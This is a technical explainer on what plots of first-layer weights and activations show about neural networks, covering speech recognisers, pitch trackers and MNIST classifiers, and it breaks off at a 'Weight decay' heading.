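# What first-layer weights and hidden activations reveal about what a neural network has learned

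## Weights, activations and three claims a plot might support

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that turns one list of numbers into another. The input may be the pixels of a photograph or successive readings from a microphone, and the output may be a score for each object or musical genre the network has to tell apart. The function contains adjustable numbers, from a few thousand to many billions, most of which are weights. Training starts with small random values for these numbers and changes them step by step to bring the outputs on a set of examples closer to the right answers. The final values contain whatever the network has learned.

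Anyone who has the network can plot those values, or feed it an input and plot the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to its output. Researchers have made such plots for decades. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work on the inner mechanisms of networks, describes how Jeffrey Elman in 1991 traced the internal states of a small network as it processed a sentence word by word. It also describes how Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus in 2014 found edge detectors in the early layers of an image network and responses to more complex patterns in later layers. These plots are easy to make, but it is hard to say what follows from them.

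### Layers, units and weights

The basic element is the unit, also called a neuron. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products, adds a further number called the bias, and passes the total through a nonlinear function f:

h = f(w·x + b), where w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The result h is the unit's activation for the input x. Ng's lecture notes *Sparse autoencoder* (2011) use the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), for f, which gives values between 0 and 1. They also mention the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), which ranges from −1 to 1. The rectified linear unit (ReLU), which became popular later, returns its argument if that is positive and zero otherwise. For example, with inputs (1, 0, 2), weights (0.5, −1, 0.25) and a bias of −0.4, the weighted sum is 1.0, adding the bias gives 0.6, and a ReLU returns 0.6. With a bias of −1.4, the total is −0.4, so the same unit returns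 zero.

A layer is a set of units that share the same inputs and are not connected to each other. Its activations are the inputs to the next layer, and the layers between input and output are called hidden layers. After training, the weights are fixed, but the activations change with every input. A weight plot therefore shows only the network, while a striking shape in an activation plot may come from either the network or the particular input.

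Layers differ in how they connect to their input. In a fully connected (or dense) layer every unit has its own weight for every input number. Choi, Fazekas and colleagues (2017), in *A Tutorial on Deep Learning for Music Information Retrieval*, point out what this means for sound: if the input is a list of 257 frequency values, even a tiny shift in frequency makes it, for a dense layer, a different input altogether. A convolutional layer uses a short weight vector, the kernel or filter, and slides it along the input, computing the same kind of weighted sum at every position. The output, a feature map, keeps the order of the positions, so a pattern that moves in the input moves in the map as well. A recurrent layer takes its input one time step after another and mixes each step with its own previous activations:

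hₜ = f(Uxₜ + Whₜ₋₁)

Here U holds the weights applied to the input, and W holds the weights applied to the previous hidden state. Most recurrent networks used in practice add gates, which are extra multiplications that control how much of the past state is kept, but they still keep these two kinds of weight separate.

### Sound as numbers

Sound suits this kind of inspection because signal engineers have long had tools for describing what a list of weights does to a sound. A digital recording is a sequence of samples, each the amplitude of the wave at one instant. Hugging Face's online lesson *Introduction to audio data* gives 16,000 samples per second as a common rate for speech models. At that rate, five seconds of sound become 80,000 numbers. A recording can capture frequencies only up to half its sampling rate, which here is 8,000 cycles per second, or hertz (Hz).

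The Fourier transform rewrites a stretch of samples as a sum of pure tones, giving the strength and phase (the position within the cycle) of each. The full set of strengths and phases contains the same information as the samples. But a single transform of a whole melody does not show when each note occurs. To show the timing, one cuts the recording into short overlapping frames, transforms each frame and sets the resulting strengths side by side. This table of energy by time and frequency is the spectrogram, and it normally omits the phases. The frames usually last 10 to 30 milliseconds, according to *Spectrogram features for audio and speech analysis* (McLoughlin, Pham and colleagues, 2026).

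Many networks built for pictures also accept spectrograms, but McLoughlin and colleagues warn that a spectrogram's two axes do not behave like those of a photograph. Moving a cat to the upper left corner of a photograph does not change what it is. Moving a sound later along the time axis only changes when it happens, but moving it far along the frequency axis can turn it into another sound.

Many spectrograms use the mel scale, which is based on human pitch perception and has finer steps at low frequencies. The usual formula is m = 2595 log₁₀(1 + f/700), with f in hertz. The range from 0 to 1,000 Hz covers 1,000 mels, while the range from 7,000 to 8,000 Hz covers only about 138. *From Objectives to Applications* (2026), a review of audio models that learn without human labels, identifies two dominant input formats in current systems: the raw waveform and time-frequency tables such as the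 mel spectrogram (with energies on a logarithmic scale).

### Why the first layer can be drawn

A first-layer unit has one weight for each input number, so its weights can be displayed in the same form as the input, whether that is a stretch of samples, a spectrogram or an image. This doesn't work directly in deeper layers, where each weight multiplies the activation of an earlier unit and means little unless one knows what that unit computes. In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) observe that vision research quite commonly includes pictures of first-layer weights but quite rarely of any others.

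Choi and colleagues show first-layer kernels from two music-tagging networks, one that takes raw samples and one that takes mel spectrograms. In the raw-sample network, the kernels look like waves with various fundamental frequencies and contain harmonics (multiples of the fundamental). In the spectrogram network, the kernels cover only three by three cells, and some resemble the vertical and horizontal edge detectors found in image networks. The edges mean something different here because the axes are time and frequency. With time running from left to right, a vertical edge is a moment when energy rises or falls across neighbouring frequencies, and a horizontal edge is the border between a loud band and a quiet one.

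### The input that maximises the weighted sum

The justification for reading such a drawing as "what the unit responds to" is a short piece of geometry, which engineers know as the matched-filter argument. The weighted sum can be written as

w·x = ‖w‖ ‖x‖ cos θ

where ‖w‖ and ‖x‖ are the lengths of the two vectors (the square root of the sum of squares) and θ is the angle between them. Fix the length of x at some value ρ. Only the angle can then vary, the cosine is largest at θ = 0, and so the best input is x = ρw/‖w‖, a copy of the weights up to scale. Ng derives the picture of a hidden unit in this way. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, start from the same fact. For units in deeper layers they must search for the best input by repeated small improvements, while in the first layer the answer is the filter itself.

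For a two-dimensional example, let w = (3, 4), which has length 5. Among inputs of length 1, (0.6, 0.8) gives the largest weighted sum, 5, while (1, 0) gives 3 and (−0.8, 0.6) gives 0. If inputs can differ in length, a poor match such as (10, 0) can give a larger sum, in this case 30. In audio, a loud sound that fits the filter badly can likewise give a larger sum than a quiet one that fits it perfectly. This is why *How Neural Networks See (Part 1)*, a set of lecture slides by Guerzhoy and Zhang (2018), advises bringing all inputs to a similar magnitude.

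Many different inputs also give the unit the same weighted sum. The input (5/3, 0) gives 5, as the winner does, because adding anything at right angles to w leaves the sum unchanged. A unit with 784 inputs has 783 independent directions at right angles to its weights. The weight picture shows the input that gives the largest weighted sum for its length, but the inputs that activate the unit in practice may look different.

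The argument covers only w·x. Ng explicitly leaves out the bias, which doesn't affect which input is best, because adding a constant does not move the maximum. The bias does affect whether the unit ever becomes active. If the unit above has a ReLU and a bias of −6, its activation is zero for every input of length 1, though the picture of its weights is unchanged. The nonlinear function doesn't move the maximum either, as long as it always increases, but it changes the contrast around it. A sigmoid turns the sums 5 and 3 into 0.993 and 0.953, which makes a perfect match hard to tell from a mediocre one.

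Guerzhoy and Zhang note that the meaning of a high value in a hidden unit depends on how that unit connects to the output layer. A unit whose outgoing weights are all zero contributes nothing to the output, even if its filter shows a clear pattern. The sign of a filter can also be arbitrary. Reversing the signs of a tanh unit's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights turns the plot of its filter into a negative but leaves the network's output unchanged.

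### The standard example: handwritten digits

The best-known plot of first-layer weights comes from networks that classify handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Each image is 28 by 28 pixels, so each first-layer unit has 784 weights. The plot shows these weights as a 28-by-28 picture, with low weights dark and high weights light.

The simplest network for the task has no hidden layer, only ten output units, one per digit. ml4a, an online introduction to machine learning, shows that the ten weight pictures then look like blurred digits. The unit for 0 has a light ring and a dark centre. Its output has to be high for zeros, which are empty in the middle, and low for other digits, which tend to have ink there. Each weight in this network affects only one digit's score, so it is fair to read each picture as a template.

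When a hidden layer of ten units is added between the input and the output, the first-layer weights no longer form a template for each digit. Some of the new pictures resemble pseudo-digits, and others resemble half loops, diagonal lines or holes. Each hidden unit now feeds all ten outputs, so its picture cannot stand for any one of them. What a unit contributes to the score for 0 also depends on the second layer of weights. ml4a reports that the output for 0 gives positive weight to units whose pictures are light along the outer rim and negative weight to those whose pictures are light in the middle.

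scikit-learn's *Visualization of MLP weights on MNIST*, a page from the documentation of a widely used software library, supplies the code for a version with 40 hidden units, and the code is instructive about the plot itself. The network makes eight passes through the training images and classifies about 95% of the test images correctly. The figure shows 16 of the 40 units. All share one grey scale, which runs only from half the lowest weight in the layer to half the highest, so that the more extreme weights all appear as plain black or white. According to the same page, longer training would give the weights a much smoother appearance. How grainy the pictures look is thus partly a matter of when training stopped.

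Pixel values in this example run from 0 to 1, but some weights are negative, so the input that the matched-filter argument singles out would need impossible negative pixels. If the only limit is that each pixel lies between 0 and 1, the best image is white wherever the weight is positive and black elsewhere, which is a much cruder picture than the weights. The corners of digit images are almost always black, with a pixel value of 0. Training changes a first-layer weight in proportion to the input it multiplies, so the weights for these corner pixels stay close to their random starting values. Part of the speckle in these pictures is therefore left over from initialisation rather than learned.

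### Response, presence and reliance

Suppose a network identifies the instrument in a recording, and one of its first-layer filters, plotted as a waveform, looks like a 440 Hz tone. Saying that the network "has learned to detect 440 Hz" combines three claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

A claim of response is that one unit's activation is high when the input contains a certain pattern and lower when it does not. The weights, the bias and the function f determine a first-layer unit's activation for any input, so a weight plot is direct evidence for such a claim, within the limits just described. Measuring the unit's activations on real inputs with and without the pattern is still useful, because real recordings differ in loudness and contain many other sounds that overlap with the filter. For a deeper unit, the main evidence comes from such measurements or from a search for the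 input that activates it most.

A claim of presence is a claim that a layer's activations contain information about some property of the input, so that someone who had only these numbers could work out, say, the pitch of the note. The usual test is a probe, a small and often linear classifier that is trained to predict the property from the activations and then tested on new inputs. *Representation in large language models* (2025) gives the example of a translation network whose first hidden layer may or may not carry information about whether a text is in English or French. Nobody can tell by looking at the values, but a probe with a low error shows that the information is there. The information may be spread over many units, so a probe can succeed even if no single unit responds to the property.

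To say that a first layer contains information about pitch is a weak claim, because the input already contains it and a layer of random weights may well preserve it. An untrained network is therefore the natural comparison. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review of what several disciplines mean by "representation", gives the example of the retina, whose signals contain the identity of the object in view, but in a form that takes much further processing to extract. A claim that information is present should therefore specify what kind of decoder can read it out.

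A claim of reliance is that the network's output depends on the pattern or information. Baker and colleagues stress that a state can hold relevant information in an easily readable form without the network using it, and that decoding cannot show whether the network does. The instrument network's first layer could carry pitch simply because pitch is in the sound, while the network arrives at "violin" from the overtones alone. Evidence of reliance has to come from intervention, which means removing the unit or replacing its activation and measuring how the output changes.

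Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, connect this to the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ranking of causal questions, in which observations alone do not justify claims about the effects of a change. For example, a layer's activations may predict the output only because an earlier layer influences both. Even a successful intervention, they argue, supports only the claim that a change at this place alters the output under the conditions tested. It does not yet show that this place is *the* mechanism behind the behaviour.

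## Reading first-layer weights as frequency filters

In a network that takes raw samples, the weights of a first-layer unit form a short waveform. Few of these waveforms look as clean as the 440 Hz tone in the instrument example, and two that look quite different can respond to the same frequencies. A Fourier transform of the weights gives the unit's frequency response, which is much easier to read. Golik, Tüske and colleagues (2015), in *Convolutional Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling of Raw Time Signal in LVCSR*, describe the procedure for a speech recogniser (LVCSR stands for large-vocabulary continuous speech recognition), and later studies follow much the same steps:

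1. Take the N weights of one unit, w₀ to w_N₋₁, in the order of the samples they multiply.
2. Append zeros until the list has M entries, with M well above N.
3. Compute the discrete Fourier transform, Wₖ = Σₙ wₙ e^(−2πikn/M). The index k stands for the frequency k·fₛ/M, where fₛ is the sampling rate. Only the values up to half the sampling rate matter, because the rest mirror them.
4. Convert the magnitudes to decibels (dB), 20 log₁₀|Wₖ|. Doubling a magnitude adds about 6 dB, and multiplying it by ten adds 20 dB.
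5. Find the centre frequency, where the magnitude peaks, and the bandwidth. A common measure of bandwidth is the width of the range in which the response stays within 3 dB of the peak, or above roughly 71% of its magnitude.
6. Repeat this for every unit, sort the units by centre frequency and draw each response as one row of an image, with colour for decibels.

The order of units within a layer is usually arbitrary, so the image tends to look like noise unless the units are sorted. If each unit is a band-pass filter, which passes one range of frequencies and weakens those above and below it, the sorted image shows a bright curve running from low to high frequencies.

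The height of each response has an exact meaning. Suppose the input is a pure tone of amplitude 1, starting at any point in its cycle. The magnitude at the tone's frequency is the largest weighted sum that such a tone can produce. (Signal engineers describe a filter by its impulse response, which is the weight vector read backwards. Reversing the list changes the phases of the transform but not the magnitudes, so the plot stays the same.)

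### A filter with four weights

A unit with the weights (1, 0, −1, 0) and a sampling rate of 16 kHz responds to a 4 kHz tone but not to a constant input or an 8 kHz tone. Without padding, the transform of the weights has four values, at 0, 4, 8 and 12 kHz, and the last mirrors the one at 4 kHz. Only the first and third weights are nonzero, so each value is the first weight plus the third weight times a factor that depends on the frequency. The factor is 1 at 0 and 8 kHz, where the sum is 1 − 1 = 0, and −1 at 4 kHz, where the sum is 1 + 1 = 2.

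Padding the list to eight entries adds values at 2 and 6 kHz. Both values are 1.41, which is 3 dB below the peak, so the bandwidth is 4 kHz. More padding adds points on the same broad hump, 2|sin(2πf/fₛ)|, but does not narrow it.

Its width depends on how much time the filter covers. To tell two tones apart, a filter has to last long enough for one to gain about a full cycle on the other, which takes 1/Δf seconds for tones Δf hertz apart. Four weights at 16 kHz cover a quarter of a millisecond, which gives a limit of 4 kHz, as in the example. The filters of Golik and colleagues have 256 weights and cover 16 ms, so they resolve about 1/0.016 = 62.5 Hz. The appended zeros add nothing to the sum in step 3, so padding only evaluates the same 256 terms at more frequencies. The spectra in that paper have 8,000 values for the range up to 8 kHz, one per hertz, but they contain no detail finer than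 about 62.5 Hz.

Palaz, Magimai-Doss and Collobert (2016) ran into this limit in *End-to-End Acoustic Modeling using Convolutional Neural Networks for Automatic Speech Recognition*. Their first-layer filters have 30 weights and last just under 2 ms, which is too short to separate frequencies less than about 530 Hz apart. The 1,024-point transform they used gives a value every 15.6 Hz but doesn't improve this resolution. They wanted to relate peaks in the filters' output to formants, the vocal-tract resonances that distinguish vowels, but a detailed formant analysis was not practical, and they give poor frequency resolution as the first reason.

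### What the magnitude plot leaves out

The unit with weights (1, 0, −1, 0) gives a weighted sum of 2 for a 4 kHz tone whose samples are (1, 0, −1, 0). If the same tone arrives one sample later, the samples are (0, 1, 0, −1) and the sum is 0. For a delay with phase angle φ, the sum is 2 cos φ, which ranges from −2 to 2. The magnitude plot shows only the largest sum over all phases, so its value at 4 kHz is 2 whatever the delay. A unit with weights (0, 1, 0, −1) has the same magnitude plot, but its sum is 2 for the delayed tone and 0 for the original.

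This matters most in fully connected layers, where each unit sees the input at one fixed position and a sound may arrive at any point in its cycle. Hoshen, Weiss and Wilson, in *Speech Acoustic Modeling from Raw Multichannel Waveforms*, say that such a layer probably needs extra units to hold phase-shifted copies of the same filter. Weiss (2015), in *Training neural network acoustic models on (multichannel) waveforms*, summarises earlier fully connected networks as having learned similar filter shapes at different shifts.

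A convolutional layer needs only one copy of the filter. As the example filter slides along a sustained 4 kHz tone one sample at a time, it outputs 2, 0, −2, 0 and so on. For the delayed tone, it outputs 0, 2, 0, −2. Many networks follow the convolution with max pooling, which keeps only the largest output in each short window. With a window of four positions, the result is 2 for both tones. With a delay of half a sample, the four outputs are 1.41, 1.41, −1.41 and −1.41, and pooling returns 1.41, so the result still depends somewhat on phase.

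How much the pooled output still depends on a tone's phase varies with the design. Hoshen and colleagues move their filters one sample at a time and pool over 25 ms, or 400 positions, which covers nearly every phase of most tones. Golik and colleagues' two-layer network moves its filters 31 samples at a time and pools over two positions, so each window covers only two phases of a tone, and the filter may respond weakly at both.

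### Speech recognisers that learned a filterbank

Speech recognisers have traditionally taken hand-designed features as input rather than raw samples. These are most often mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs), a compact description of the spectrum derived from the energies in mel-spaced bands. Tüske, Golik and colleagues (2014), in *Acoustic modeling with deep neural networks using raw time signal for LVCSR*, removed this processing step by step to find out how much of it a neural network needs. With all of it removed, a fully connected network received only raw samples.

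Training on raw samples worked, but not as well as training on MFCCs. *Automatic Speech Recognition based on Neural Networks* (Schlüter, 2016), a set of lecture slides from the same group, gives a word error rate of 25.5% for a network with 12 hidden layers on raw samples, against 22.1% with MFCCs. According to Tüske and colleagues, the gap was much smaller with ReLUs than with sigmoids.

The weights in a fully connected layer can take any value, so its units don't have to act as frequency filters. Yet Golik and colleagues report in their follow-up paper that, according to the Fourier procedure, about 75% of the first-layer units had become relatively narrow band-pass filters. Schlüter describes the learned filterbank as roughly resembling hand-designed ones. About a quarter of the units did not fit this description, so a summary such as "the network learned a filterbank" is incomplete.

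Golik and colleagues then built the filterbank idea into the network by making the first layer convolutional. The input is 170 ms of speech, or 2,720 samples. In the version they analyse most closely, 64 filters of 256 weights each slide along this input. A second convolutional layer, with 128 filters, combines their outputs, and 10 or 11 fully connected layers follow. They trained the network on 50 hours of English broadcast speech, starting the filters from random weights.

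On raw samples, one convolutional layer with 128 filters lowered the word error rate to 23.9%, and two layers lowered it to 23.4%, which closed more than half of the gap to MFCCs. The length of the filters had little effect on the error rate. In the single-layer version, filters of 128, 256, 512 and 1,024 weights all gave between 24.1% and 24.3%, although the resolution limit is 125 Hz for the shortest filters and about 16 Hz for the longest.

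The sorted plot of the 64 filters shows mostly narrow band-pass responses, plus a few that are much broader. About 78% of the centre frequencies lie below 4 kHz, compared with 50% if they were evenly spaced in hertz and about 76% if they were evenly spaced on the mel scale, by the formula given earlier. The match with the mel figure is close, but one percentage can't establish that the whole distribution follows the mel scale. The network learned from speech, not from data about human hearing, and a spacing that suits speech may simply resemble one that suits the ear. A comparison with untrained filters is needed to tell how much of the pattern comes from training.

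### Using the sorted first layer to read the second

Once the first-layer plot shows which frequencies each filter passes, the second-layer weights can be read too. In the network of Golik and colleagues, each second-layer filter has 15 weights for each of the 64 first-layer filters, which form a grid of 64 rows and 15 columns. The columns are successive moments in time, and the rows are initially in the arbitrary order of the first-layer filters. Sorting the rows by the filters' centre frequencies puts neighbouring frequency bands next to each other, so the grid can be read much like a patch of a spectrogram, with one axis for time and one for frequency.

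Golik and colleagues found recognisable shapes in these pictures. Most weights are close to zero, except in small regions where positive weights sit next to negative ones. A filter with this pattern responds strongly when energy rises in one place and falls in another, for instance when a speech sound begins or ends. Some filters smooth the energy in several bands over time, and one passes a single band with little change over time. The pictures resemble those from networks that take hand-designed spectrograms as input. However, they are only as reliable as their row labels, which give each first-layer filter a single place in the order even if its response is broad or has two separate peaks.

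A plot of this kind can also guide the design of a network. In *Acoustic modeling of speech waveform based on multi-resolution, neural network signal processing*, Tüske, Schlüter and Ney (2018) plotted bandwidth against centre frequency for the filters of the 2014 network and found that the bandwidths varied widely. A broad filter lets through faster changes in energy than a narrow one, so a network that samples every filter's output only once every 10 ms may permanently lose information from the broad ones.

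Their new network samples the outputs every 0.625 ms and then applies further learned filters to track how the energy in each band changes. They plotted its 150 first-layer filters differently, drawing each as a patch placed by its frequency and its position within a 32 ms window. This plot shows some of the timing that a magnitude plot leaves out. Several filters with different bandwidths covered each frequency band. Many of the later filters responded to energy that rises and falls at a particular rate, below about 150 times per second, rather than only smoothing the energy.

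### Direction and patterns in time

The magnitude plot discards phase, but phase is the most informative part of the weights when a network takes input from more than one microphone. Hoshen and colleagues trained a recogniser on simulated recordings from two microphones 14 cm apart. Each first-layer filter has one set of weights per microphone and adds the two weighted sums.

The four-weight example shows why this makes a filter sensitive to direction. Suppose both microphones have the weights (1, 0, −1, 0). A 4 kHz tone from straight ahead reaches both at the same moment, and at the phase that gives the largest response, each microphone's sum is 2 and the total is 4. If the tone comes from one side and reaches the second microphone two samples later, it arrives half a cycle late, so the second sum is −2 and the total is 0. Two samples correspond to about 4 cm of extra travel, so with microphones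 14 cm apart, the source is roughly 18 degrees off centre. Shifting one microphone's weights in time would change the direction from which the tone cancels.

Hoshen and colleagues plotted each filter's response by frequency and direction of arrival. Most filters were band-pass, and the weights for the two microphones tended to have similar shapes with different delays. Some filters passed the same frequencies but suppressed sound from different directions, so they would have looked redundant in a plot of frequency alone.

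The error rates fit this reading. The network trained with noise from one fixed direction had a word error rate of 37.5% when the test noise came from the same direction, and 52.0% when it could come from any direction. A network trained with noise from many directions had error rates of about 38% in both tests. The first network evidently depended on the arrangement of sources in its training data, although this comparison does not show which filters were responsible.

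In their single-microphone network, Hoshen and colleagues also compared filters that started from random weights with filters that started as gammatone filters, a standard model of filtering in the inner ear. After training, the two sets looked similar, with band-pass responses that grew wider at higher frequencies, so the random start was enough to reach this kind of filterbank.

Networks that take spectrograms do not need the Fourier step, because their input already has a frequency axis. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2016) trained speech recognisers on spectrograms with 40 mel bands in *Deep CNNs along the Time Axis with Intermap Pooling for Robustness*. Their filters slide along time but not frequency, so each row of a filter always belongs to the same band, unlike the rows of a small kernel that slides in both directions.

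Lee and colleagues sort the learned patterns into five kinds. Some filters have narrow stripes at low frequencies, and others have broader stripes at high frequencies; both fit the harmonics of a voice. A third kind is brief in time and covers several frequencies, which would suit a detector for the start or end of a sound. The fourth is centred on a particular band, and Lee and colleagues write that these filters "presumably" detect formants. The fifth has diagonal lines at middle frequencies, which they link to changes in formants. These labels come from the shapes of the weights. The plot shows only the 22 filters with the largest weights overall, so the five kinds may not cover the rest of the layer.

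Palaz and colleagues added up the frequency responses of all the first-layer filters in each of three networks, trained on English, German and French corpora. All three layers emphasised frequencies below about 3,500 Hz and between 6,000 and 8,000 Hz. Between 4,000 and 6,500 Hz, the German and French networks matched each other but not the English one. They attribute this difference mainly to the recordings, because the English corpus consists of read speech in controlled conditions, while the other two contain spontaneous speech from real settings. The sum weights every filter equally, so it doesn't show how strongly later layers use each one.

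### CREPE and the overtones

*CREPE* (Kim, Salamon and colleagues, 2018) presents a network that estimates the pitch of a single voice or instrument. The network takes 1,024 audio samples (64 ms) and scores 360 possible pitches, spaced a fifth of a semitone apart. Its first layer has 1,024 filters. Kim and colleagues trained the network separately on two collections of synthesised music, for which they knew the exact pitch at every moment. For each collection, they plotted the sorted filter spectra next to a histogram of the pitches.

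The notes in the first collection, RWC-synth, all use the same fixed mixture of a few pure tones. Kim and colleagues found that the filters learned from it concentrate between 600 and 1,500 Hz, although the pitches lie mostly between 100 and 600 Hz.

They infer from this that the first layer distinguishes the overtones of a note, not its fundamental frequency. The inference is reasonable because overtones determine pitch. A note at 200 Hz has overtones at 400, 600, 800 and 1,000 Hz, while one at 250 Hz has them at 500, 750 and 1,000 Hz. A network that located a few overtones could work out the fundamental from their spacing. But the weights alone cannot confirm this. A filter that peaks at 900 Hz may still pass a weakened version of a strong 200 Hz fundamental, and later layers could amplify it. Testing the inference would require removing the fundamental or the overtones from the sound and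 seeing whether the estimated pitch changes.

The second collection, MDB-stem-synth, has 230 tracks with 25 instruments and much more varied timbre. Some of the filters learned from it still peak well above the range of the pitches, but most overlap with that range. Kim and colleagues suggest that harmonics are enough when all notes share one timbre, but that the network also needs filters that capture the fundamental directly when timbre varies. The two collections also differ in size and musical content, so the comparison cannot isolate the cause. The network's estimates fall within half a semitone of the true pitch for 99.9% of moments in the first collection and 96.7% in the second.

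### Large speech models and recent front ends

Many newer speech models also start from raw samples, but with much shorter filters. *Comparative Analysis of the wav2vec 2.0 Feature Extractor* (Vieting, Schlüter and Ney, 2023) studies the front end of wav2vec 2.0, a widely used model that learns from unlabelled speech before any training on transcripts. Its first layer has 512 filters with ten weights each. Ten samples last 0.625 ms, which limits the frequency resolution to 1,600 Hz.

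The learned filters are band-pass but wide, and they weaken frequencies outside their band only slightly. Their centre frequencies are spaced roughly evenly in hertz. About 14% of the filters peak at 0 Hz and another 10% at 8 kHz, the two ends of the range. Several have more than one passband, so the centre frequency used to sort the filters describes these poorly.

Vieting and colleagues compared the pre-trained filters with filters of the same design that they trained from scratch on transcribed speech. The two plots look very similar. However, a recogniser trained on top of the whole pre-trained front end, which was kept fixed, had a word error rate of 7.8% on the harder of two test sets, compared with 7.5% for the front end trained from scratch. The plot covers only the first of several convolutional layers, so the difference may lie in the others. When the researchers fed pure tones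 through the complete front end, the centre frequencies were less evenly spaced than in the first layer. For a model with such short filters, the first-layer plot only partly shows how the front end analyses frequency.

In *Unified Learnable 2D Convolutional Feature Extraction for ASR*, Vieting, Hilmes and colleagues (2025), from the same group, compared several front ends for automatic speech recognition (ASR) on 960 hours of audiobook recordings. They aimed to remove as many hand-designed elements as possible. Their own front end has a first layer of 128 filters with 256 weights each, followed by six two-dimensional convolutional layers with three-by-three kernels, of the kind common in image networks. Its word error rate on the harder test set was 5.9%, compared with 6.3% for a front end with the wav2vec 2.0 design and 6.0% for an older learned design modelled on auditory features. The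 hand-designed front end, an ordinary mel spectrogram with logarithmic energies, still had the lowest error rate, at 5.6%.

The new front end started from random weights and learned band-pass filters similar to those of a gammatone filterbank. In a version with 80 filters, the researchers compared random starting weights, gammatone starting weights, and gammatone filters kept fixed throughout training. All three had an error rate of 5.9% on the harder test set. Training can therefore produce a good filterbank from scratch, but in this recogniser it was no better than the existing gammatone filterbank.

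Across these networks, the longer filters have the narrower passbands:

| Network | First-layer filters | Weights per filter | Resolution limit | Learned responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golik and colleagues | 64 | 256 | 62.5 Hz | Mostly narrow band-pass |
| Hoshen and colleagues, one microphone | 40 | 400 | 40 Hz | Band-pass, wider at high frequencies |
| Palaz and colleagues | 80 | 30 | 533 Hz | Different emphases, each spread over the whole range |
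| Vieting and colleagues, wav2vec 2.0 | 512 | 10 | 1,600 Hz | Wide band-pass, some with several passbands |
| Vieting and colleagues, 2D front end | 128 | 256 | 62.5 Hz | Band-pass, similar to gammatone filters |

A wide response in such a plot may therefore reflect the designer's choice of filter length more than anything the network learned about sound.

Later layers can also influence the first-layer filters. The 2025 paper shows the frequency responses both sorted and in their original order. The original order looks random for the wav2vec 2.0 design and the older learned design, but the new front end has runs of neighbouring filters whose centre frequencies rise or fall steadily. Vieting and colleagues say the likely reason is that a three-by-three kernel combines only three neighbouring filters at a time, so it helps to have related frequency bands side by side. Lee and colleagues saw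 something similar in 2016 in a network that kept only the largest output from each group of four first-layer filters. Most groups came to contain filters of one kind, and in some groups the filters had the same pattern at slightly different frequencies, although the training objective did not require this.

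## Noisy weights and what smoothing does to them

The first-layer weights of a trained network often look like a recognisable shape covered in noise. The speckled digit pictures are one example, and audio filters can look similar. *Interpretable Convolutional Filters with SincNet* (Ravanelli and Bengio, 2018) shows several filters from a network that identifies speakers, including one whose frequency response looks like noise and another that passes several separate bands. Researchers sometimes smooth such weights, either when plotting them or during training. Whether this is justified depends on where the noise comes from. It can be left over from the random starting values, but training can also add roughness, and the network may use some of that roughness.

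### Why training leaves some of the starting noise in place

Training lowers the loss L, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers. Plain gradient descent computes the gradient, which shows how L changes with each weight, and moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction. The weights of a first-layer unit affect L only through the weighted sum z = w·x + b, so the chain rule gives

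∂L/∂w = (∂L/∂z) x

The factor ∂L/∂z is a single number, so the gradient for one training input is a multiple of that input. For a batch of inputs x₁ to xₘ, call these numbers δ₁ to δₘ. One step with learning rate η is then

w ← w − η(δ₁x₁ + … + δₘxₘ)

After any number of training steps, the weights equal their starting values plus some weighted sum of training inputs. The starting weights can themselves be split into a weighted sum of training inputs and a remainder, u, at right angles to all of them. Training can change the first part but not u, and u doesn't affect the training loss because u·x = 0 for every training input x.

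Suppose a unit has two weights, and every training input is a multiple of (2, 1). The starting weights (0.1, 0.3) are the sum of (0.2, 0.1), which points along the inputs, and (−0.1, 0.2), which is at right angles to them. If training raises the first part to (0.8, 0.4) and leaves the second unchanged, the final weights are (0.7, 0.6). A plot of the weights shows this sum, but the training data determined only the (0.8, 0.4) part.

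The argument holds for a network of any depth, because the layers above the unit enter it only through the numbers δ. In a convolutional layer, the inputs are the stretches of signal under the filter at each position. The argument also covers momentum, a common refinement in which each step includes a share of the previous one. *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning* (Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues, 2017) explains this for a linear model.

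Advani and Saxe (2017), in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, call the directions in which no learning occurs a "frozen subspace". Real data usually vary at least slightly in every direction, but far more in some than in others. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) report in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* that 153 of the 784 directions in the MNIST digits account for 95% of the variance. For a linear network, Advani and Saxe show that the distance between a weight and its target value shrinks in proportion to e^(−vt/τ), where v is the variance of the inputs in that direction, t is the training time and τ is a constant. A direction with a hundredth of the variance therefore takes a hundred times as long to learn.

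Longer training doesn't always help. If the training answers contain random errors, the network gradually fits these too, and Advani and Saxe find that the resulting error in the weights is proportional to 1/√v. So the directions with little variance start out noisy, lose this noise slowly, and then pick up the most new noise.

### Speech and the high frequencies

Ma, Pan and Farahmand (2023) do the same analysis by frequency in *Understanding the robustness difference between stochastic gradient descent and adaptive gradient methods*. In their linear model, each step of gradient descent multiplies the weight error at a given frequency by 1 − ησ², where σ² is the average energy of the inputs at that frequency. If the inputs have no energy at a frequency, the factor is 1 and the weights' component at that frequency keeps its starting value.

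Vowels and other voiced sounds have most of their energy at low frequencies. Suppose a set of recordings has 30 dB (a thousand times) less energy at 7 kHz than at 500 Hz. Training then adjusts the weights' 7 kHz component about a thousand times more slowly than their 500 Hz component. Random starting weights have on average the same energy at every frequency, so with 16 kHz sampling, half their energy lies above 4 kHz. Telephone speech converted from 8 to 16 kHz sampling has almost no energy above 4 kHz. A filter trained on it by plain gradient descent would therefore keep roughly half the energy of its starting noise, visible as fine jitter when the filter's waveform is plotted.

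There is less reason to assume that high-frequency detail is noise in filters for ordinary wideband speech, because sounds such as "s" have much of their energy above 4 kHz. The speech networks of Palaz and colleagues emphasised the range from 6 to 8 kHz.

The leftover part of the weights has no effect on the network's output for the training data, but it can affect the output for other inputs. For example, filters trained on telephone speech would let through a hiss at 6 kHz, which could change the output. Melamed and colleagues prove a similar result for two-layer ReLU networks with a trained first layer. If there are enough directions in which the training data have no component, a small change to the input in those directions can reverse the network's classification.

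### Weight decay

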